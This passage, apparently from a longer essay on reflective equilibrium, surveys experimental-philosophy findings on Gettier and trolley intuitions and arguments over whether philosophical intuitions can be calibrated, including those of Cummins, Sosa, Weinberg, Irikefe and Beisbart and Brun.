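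When participants were first asked whether the character knows, substantial majorities of the Americans, Brazilians and Japanese said no, but only about a third of the Bengali speakers did. Participants then chose between saying that the character knows and saying that the character "feels like" they know but doesn't actually know. This time a majority in every country said the character doesn't know, and the countries did not differ significantly.

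Machery and colleagues suspect that the difference on the first question comes from the Bengali verb *jáná*, which doesn't always separate knowing from believing. That is plausible, because fewer than 2.5% of the Bengali speakers denied knowledge in a straightforward case, so many of them did distinguish it from the Gettier cases. But the second question also makes it easier to deny knowledge, because people can do so while acknowledging how things seem to the character. Agreement is weaker than it looks if finding it depends on which question the researcher chooses.

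In the largest study, *Registered Replication Report*, Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) tested 4,724 people in 19 regions with three stories. Participants were 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge in ordinary cases of justified true belief than in matching Gettier cases. The size of the effect varied by story and was smallest for one about a counterfeit object, where it was similar to the effect in an earlier experiment that had reported no evidence of a difference. Many people in many places therefore seem to distinguish knowledge from justified true belief, but how strongly depends on details that a philosopher might have thought irrelevant.

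### How stable are philosophical intuitions?

Joshua Knobe, one of the founders of experimental philosophy, went much further. He argued that philosophical intuitions are extraordinarily robust across demographic groups, and cautiously suggested that the capacities behind them may be partly innate. His evidence came from cross-cultural studies, research on children and replications. The replication record favours him. Using a list compiled in 2014, Kim and Yuan calculated that 85% of experimental philosophy studies reporting a demographic effect had failed to replicate, compared with 14% of the others. *Brief Changes to the Situation Don’t Have Much Impact on Judgments* (Knobe 2024) defends a similar claim about passing circumstances, such as room temperature or background music.

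Stich and Machery replied that Knobe had given a misleading picture of the research. Stich had by then co-written a paper suggesting that the Gettier intuition is universal, so he was not simply defending the 2001 results. The same paper describes robust evidence for cultural differences in intuitions about another famous case. In Saul Kripke's story, the man everyone calls Gödel stole his theorem from someone named Schmidt, and the question is whether people who use the name "Gödel" are talking about the thief or about Schmidt. Philosophers have used intuitions about this case to choose between theories of reference.

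Moral judgements also vary between groups. Weinberg and colleagues were partly inspired by Jonathan Haidt's interviews about disgusting but harmless acts, conducted in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities. In one story, a man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. People of low socioeconomic status tended to judge this seriously wrong, while people of high status did not. In most of the stories, socioeconomic status made more difference than country.

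More recently, Edmond Awad and colleagues analysed how 70,000 people in 42 countries answered three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. In every country, people found diverting a runaway trolley onto one person more acceptable than pushing someone in front of it. But the proportion who accepted each sacrifice varied considerably between countries.

A result like this can support either side. Knobe can point out that people everywhere rank the cases in the same order, and Stich and Machery can point out that levels of acceptance differ. For reflective equilibrium, the levels matter as well as the ordering, because two people can agree that pushing is worse than diverting and still need different principles if only one of them thinks pushing is wrong.

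Disagreement within groups matters for the same reason. In the replications that kept the original answer options, between 14% and 23% of Western participants said Bob knows. Some may have misread the story, but probably not all. The argument from the black box was about cultures and classes because differences between them are hard to dismiss as individual mistakes, but the problem of whose intuitions to use can also arise between two students in the same classroom.

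### Do people who disagree mean the same thing by "know"?

Even if a difference between groups held up, the groups might not be disagreeing. Frank Jackson has argued that if two people understand a standard Gettier case and still give different answers about it, they have different concepts of knowledge. On his view they don't really disagree, just as two people who use "football" for different games don't. Ernest Sosa made the related point that readers fill in a story with their own assumptions, so members of different groups may be judging different situations. For example, a reader who assumes that Bob has recently ridden in Jill's new car has a good reason to say that Bob knows it is American.

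Weinberg and colleagues anticipated one version of this objection. People sometimes say "I just knew it" when they only felt certain, and some groups might have answered in that sense. They designed the coin story to detect this, and almost nobody in any group said that Dave knew. This result rules out that meaning but leaves many others possible. Stich conceded that nobody has an agreed test for when two people mean different things by a word, but he thought researchers could still make progress by rewording the stories and questions, as Machery and colleagues did with their second question.

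If the groups mean different things by the same word, their intuitions would not contradict one another. Each group's intuitions could be a good guide to its own concept, but philosophers could no longer assume that theirs were a guide to everyone's. We would also have to ask which concept should govern how we form beliefs. Stich had raised the same question about standards of reasoning.

Defenders of reflective equilibrium can also reply that the method starts from considered judgements, and students filling in a survey may not have thought carefully about their answers. Philip Kitcher put an extreme version of this objection to Weinberg and colleagues, suggesting that the intuitions that count are those people hold after long reflection and discussion. They conceded that they had not tested such intuitions, but saw no evidence that reflection would remove the differences between groups.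 Reflection might even create new differences, if people's conclusions depend on the order in which they meet the examples. The failed replications weaken the first part of this answer, since they leave less initial difference for reflection to remove. They do not show whether careful reflection brings people closer to the truth.

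## Cummins's argument that intuitions cannot be calibrated

Even if everyone in every country judged that Bob doesn't know, they could all be wrong. The philosopher Robert Cummins asked how anyone would find out. He argued that there is no useful way to check philosophical intuitions, whether or not people share them, and that philosophers should have no faith in them.

In *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, Cummins (1998) described the method as a familiar scientific procedure under a new name. Scientists build a theory to account for their observations. When an observation doesn't fit, they dismiss it as noise if they have grounds to, and otherwise change the theory. Reflective equilibrium treats intuitions in the same way, and Cummins thought that whatever authority it has comes from this resemblance. But fitting a theory to observations is worthwhile only if the observations are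 good.

Irikefe lays out Cummins's argument in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* as follows. Scientists can calibrate the instruments they observe with. When Galileo saw mountains on the moon, his opponents could reasonably ask whether his telescope had produced them. Cummins thinks the right response was to point the telescope at something whose size, shape and distance Galileo already knew, and check for distortions.

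To do the same for intuitions about fairness, we would need a test key, such as a list of ways to divide a cake with the correct verdict on each. Cummins set four conditions on a key:

- It must give access to the subject itself, in this case fairness.
- Its answers can't come from intuitions about fairness, because those are what we are testing.
- They can't come from any other source that needs calibrating. This excludes the intuitions of experts, unless the experts rely on a theory instead.
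- Its cases can't be ones on which everyone already agrees, because we would know in advance that the person we are testing will pass.

Only a fully developed theory of fairness, accepted for virtues such as simplicity and fertility, could meet all four. But anyone with that theory could use it to settle questions about fairness directly. Cummins concluded that intuition is useless, "since it can be calibrated only when it is not needed". This threatens the evidential reading in particular, because equilibrium is poor evidence if nobody has reason to trust the intuitions that go into it.

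Calibrated intuitions can be useful in some fields. A chess program can check a grandmaster's feel for a position, and the grandmaster still needs that feel during a game. Calibration doesn't help philosophers much, though, because they use intuitions as evidence for a theory, and someone who already has the correct theory to check intuitions against doesn't need evidence for it.

### Where intuitions come from

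We might trust intuitions without testing them if we knew they came from a good source. Cummins considered five possible sources and argued that none would make intuitions a reliable guide to their subject.

One suggestion is that anyone who has the concept of knowledge can tell which cases it covers. Cummins replied that a concept is just a set of beliefs, so a person's concept of an elevator is everything they believe about elevators. An intuition that came from a concept would only repeat what the person already believed. This theory of concepts is doubtful because, as Jerry Fodor pointed out, people seem able to share a concept while holding different beliefs. Otherwise two people with very different views about justice couldn't disagree about it.

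Cummins thought that intuitions most plausibly come from tacit theories and that these theories are probably inaccurate. If so, philosophers can always explain away an opponent's intuition as the product of a bad tacit theory, and the opponent has no way to show otherwise. But a tacit theory can be accurate in some cases and inaccurate in others. People can catch balls without being able to state a law of motion, yet many expect a ball dropped by a runner to fall straight down. If intuitions about knowledge are similar, we need to find out which cases they get wrong.

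Another objection is that Cummins must use intuitions himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intuition concedes that we can't independently calibrate intuitions, but argues that scepticism about all intuitions about justification undermines itself, because the sceptic's own principles about justified belief rest on such intuitions. Cummins had a reply much like Stich's. People who trust intuitions and find his premises intuitive ought to accept his conclusion, in which case their trust in intuitions has refuted itself.

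### Can observation pass the same test?

Ernest Sosa replied that nobody can calibrate observation as a whole either. We check one kind of observation against another, and we can do the same with intuitions. Sosa thought that if this is good enough for observation, it should be good enough for intuition.

Irikefe illustrates the point with an eye test. An optician shows someone a chart and compares their answers with what is on it. But the optician has to see the chart too, so the test relies on the optician's eyesight. If a second optician has tested the first, that test relied on the second optician's eyesight. Someone in the chain must have vision that nobody has calibrated, which violates Cummins's third condition. Galileo's test also violates it, because people learn the size and shape of a tower by looking at it or measuring it.

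Brian Weatherson saw a difference between perception and intuition. Perception divides into natural kinds, such as sight and touch, which can check one another. It is hard to see how to divide intuitions so that some kinds could check the rest. Irikefe answers that touch also needs calibrating, so using it to check sight is like checking one thermometer against another that nobody has tested.

But two untested sources can support each other if their errors are independent. Suppose someone has to identify which of ten shapes is on a table, once by sight and once by touch. If both answers were random, they would match about one time in ten. If they match nearly every time, the most likely explanation is that both depend on the actual shape. This is good evidence that both senses are reliable, so Cummins's third condition is too strict. But we mostly lack this kind of evidence for intuitions.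 Two people may share an intuition about Bob because it is right, but they may also share it because they have similar minds or took the same course.

Another advantage of observation is that mistakes often cause trouble. When engineers misjudge a rocket's path, it misses the moon, but it is hard to say what trouble would follow from a wrong verdict about Bob. Irikefe replies that practical successes and failures can't prove perception reliable to a determined sceptic, because we have to use perception to recognise them. That is true, but we don't have to satisfy the sceptic to notice this difference between observation and intuition.

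### Extrapolating from easy cases

Cummins assumed that calibrating intuitions would take independently known answers across the whole subject, but Galileo's telescope was never checked that way. As Edouard Machery pointed out, Galileo could check it against towers on earth but not against the mountains of the moon, and opponents such as Martin Horky used this against him. Galileo had to assume that the telescope worked the same way on the moon as on earth.

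Weinberg, Crowley and colleagues (2012), in *Intuition & Calibration*, call this extrapolative calibration. It combines a set of cases in which we already know the instrument is accurate with a theory of the instrument that gives us a reason to expect it to be accurate in other cases too.

Weinberg and colleagues argued that no kind of intuition currently has both a set of cases in which it is known to be accurate and a theory that extends this trust to philosophical cases. We can trust everyday judgements, for example that a friend knows her own address, but we have no theory that extends this trust to most of the cases philosophers discuss. For the intuitions of experts, or those that survive reflection or feel especially clear, we have theories that would cover philosophical cases, but nobody has established that these intuitions are accurate in any set of cases. Weinberg and colleagues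 allowed that philosophers may find a way to calibrate intuitions in future.

Irikefe thinks such a theory already exists. Several philosophers have argued that we judge philosophical cases with the same abilities we use every day. Jennifer Nagel, for instance, compares recognising that someone lacks knowledge in a Gettier case to seeing that a friend looks sad. Irikefe treats this continuity as the missing theory, but limits it to cases that could easily happen in the world as it is. One Gettier case passes this test. A man phones a hospital to ask about his missing wife and learns that a patient with her name is there. The patient is someone else, but his wife is in a different hospital. Stories about people who split in two or step out of a teleporter fail the test, because they would require different laws of biology or physics.

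The problem with this proposal is its starting point. Everyday success confirms our ability to recognise true beliefs, and perhaps reliable people, but it is much weaker evidence that we can distinguish knowledge from a belief that is true by luck, as Gettier cases require. If we miss the bus because we relied on someone who "knew" when it left, we learn something about whom to trust. But a lucky true belief would get us to the bus as well as knowledge would. Similarly, Bob is right only by luck that Jill drives an American car, yet anyone who takes his word for it will come to no harm.

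Irikefe also accepts that being realistic is only a rough sign of a good case and that experiments settle whether a case is good. These experiments test whether people's answers change with irrelevant details. The Truetemp case, in which a rock rewires someone's brain into a perfect thermometer, is unrealistic, but it does well on this test, as the next experiments show. Irikefe has given philosophers a sensible way to choose cases, but has not shown that the resulting verdicts are true.

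### Agreement without accuracy

Suppose a factory makes kitchen scales that all read five grams too high, and each scale also has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one gram. If we weigh a 500-gram bag of flour on 100 of these scales, averaging the readings reduces the random error to about 1/√100 = 0.1 grams, but the average is still about 505 grams. Buying more scales from the same factory would not reveal the five-gram error, but we could discover it by using a standard weight or a scale with a different design.

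Disagreement is more informative. If one scale shows 505 grams and another 510, at least one is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing what the flour weighs. The same is true if one scale gives different readings for the same bag. We can therefore look for some errors in intuitions without a test key, by checking whether people's answers change when nothing relevant has changed.

In an experiment of this kind, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine that a disease would kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people, 72%, chose the certain option. Other participants read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die. The options were the same, but 78% of this group chose the gamble.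 If one option is better, about half the answers across the two groups were wrong, whichever option it is.

A stable intuition can still be mistaken. The Experimental Philosophy Blog points out that someone can have the intuition that the safe option is right in the first version, that the risky one is right in the second, and that the right answer can't differ between them. All three may persist even when the person considers them together, but they can't all be true.

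### Order effects and the expertise defence

Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, reported that answers to the Truetemp case depend on which story people read first. Participants were less willing to say that Charles knows the temperature after reading a clear case of knowledge, and more willing after reading a clear case of someone who lacks it. Neither story gives any information about Charles, so people's intuitions about him seem to vary with something irrelevant to whether he knows.

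Two later studies found more evidence for the effect, but larger studies have cast doubt on it. Adrian Ziółkowski ran three experiments, one in Polish and two in English, and found no effect of the earlier story. Ziółkowski, Machery and others then ran three more, with samples large enough to have a good chance of detecting the effect, and could not reproduce it consistently. The Truetemp case is therefore now poor evidence that intuitions about knowledge are unstable.

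Wording can still affect people's answers. Izumi and colleagues gave Japanese speakers Kripke's story about Gödel and Schmidt in two versions. When the questions contained ambiguous noun phrases, 30.6% of 111 people gave the answer Kripke favoured. When the researchers removed the ambiguity, 50% of 110 people did. The ambiguity may explain some of the apparent cultural difference in answers to that story. The result also shows that researchers can find and correct a distortion without knowing which theory of reference is true.

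Many philosophers reply to results like these with the expertise defence. They argue that philosophers should have better intuitions about philosophical cases than students do, just as physicists have better intuitions about physics than beginners do, so surveys of students are irrelevant. But chess players improve partly because they lose games when they misjudge a position. Philosophers who misjudge a Gettier case usually have only their colleagues' disagreement to correct them. Cummins observed that in one debate, about what determines the content of thoughts, people without the standard intuition were not invited to take part. If so, agreement among experts may partly reflect who stays in the field.

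Researchers can directly test the defence's claim that experts are less affected by irrelevant factors. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave moral dilemmas to hundreds of professional philosophers in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as it affected those of other academics and non-academics. It also affected which general moral principles the philosophers later endorsed. This is more serious for reflective equilibrium than a change in a single verdict, because it means trained people can arrive at different principles depending on which case they consider first.

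In a second study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. The scenarios included a version of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. The effects of order and wording were no smaller for these participants, even for philosophers who reported expertise on the issue. This matters for reflective equilibrium because Rawls wanted considered judgements, not first reactions. Later, Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested five well-known biases and found that expert ethicists were subject to some of them, though they did slightly better than other people in some cases.

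These studies concern moral dilemmas and risky choices, so they don't show that philosophers' intuitions about knowledge are unstable. Deliberation also doesn't always change people's answers. *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable* (Knobe 2020) notes that an important study had seemed to find that more deliberate thinking shifts people's judgements, but the result failed to replicate. The expertise defence may still be true of some subjects, but philosophers can't assume it is true of theirs.

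### Can philosophers do without intuitions?

All of these objections apply only if philosophers use intuitions as evidence. Cappelen argues in *Précis of Philosophy without Intuitions* that they don't characteristically do so, and that experimental philosophy therefore rests on a false assumption. Max Deutsch similarly holds that philosophers support their verdicts about cases with arguments. Gettier, for example, supported his verdict that Smith lacks knowledge by explaining that Smith's belief is true because of the coins in Smith's own pocket, which Smith knows nothing about.

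This is a fair description of what Gettier wrote, but the explanation also needs support, including a reason why it should matter that Smith is unaware of what makes his belief true. Avner Baz objects that such arguments often take the form of the theory philosophers are supposed to be testing. If we judge that Smith lacks knowledge because we already think knowledge excludes luck, our verdict isn't independent evidence for that view.

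Baz also faults the way philosophers ask about cases. When you tell someone in ordinary life that a colleague knows the way, they may rely on the colleague and blame you if they get lost. But if you give the wrong answer about a Gettier case, you risk only "bumping your head against the philosophical consensus". On this view, philosophers' verdicts don't get corrected the way everyday uses of "know" do.

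Irikefe replies, first, that having something at stake can make people's judgement worse. In a survey of almost 700 Americans, 15% of Trump voters said that a photograph of Trump's half-empty inauguration showed more people than one of Obama's crowded inauguration, compared with 3% of non-voters. Irikefe's second reply is that judgements about imaginary cases are connected with everyday attitudes. Guy Kahane and colleagues found that people who would sacrifice one person to save several were also more lenient about business misconduct, such as an executive padding an expense account. The correlation was 0.25, so one measure accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other, and both measures were questionnaires. The result counts against Baz's claim of a complete break between philosophy and everyday life, but two sets of judgements can be connected without either being accurate.

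Beisbart and Brun don't define the method by intuitions. On their approach, where a subject does need intuitions, the person reflecting should include a background theory about when intuitions are trustworthy, and drop any judgements that theory discredits. Some people may be unable to reach equilibrium from their starting beliefs, in which case the method doesn't justify those beliefs.

They also agree with critics that making beliefs fit together can't create credibility from nothing. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose ten people independently answer a yes-or-no question, each with probability r of being right, and we have no other information. If they all give the same answer, the probability that it is correct is

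r¹⁰ / (r¹⁰ + (1 − r)¹⁰).

If r is 0.5, each person does no better than a coin toss, so the result is 0.5 and their agreement provides no evidence. If r is 0.6, the result is about 0.98. Agreement can turn weak evidence into strong evidence if there is some evidence to begin with and the errors are independent.

Beisbart and Brun therefore require some of the beliefs in the final equilibrium to have credibility of their own. They leave it to theories of perception, memory and intuition to say which beliefs these are. They think it plausible that people can judge the credibility of their own beliefs reasonably well, and that only a sceptic about justification in general would deny that people can do this to some degree. But someone can trust most of their beliefs and still doubt a verdict about Bob. A defender of the method who wants to use that verdict has to explain why it is more likely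 to be right than a coin toss, and the best explanation so far is extrapolation from everyday judgements.
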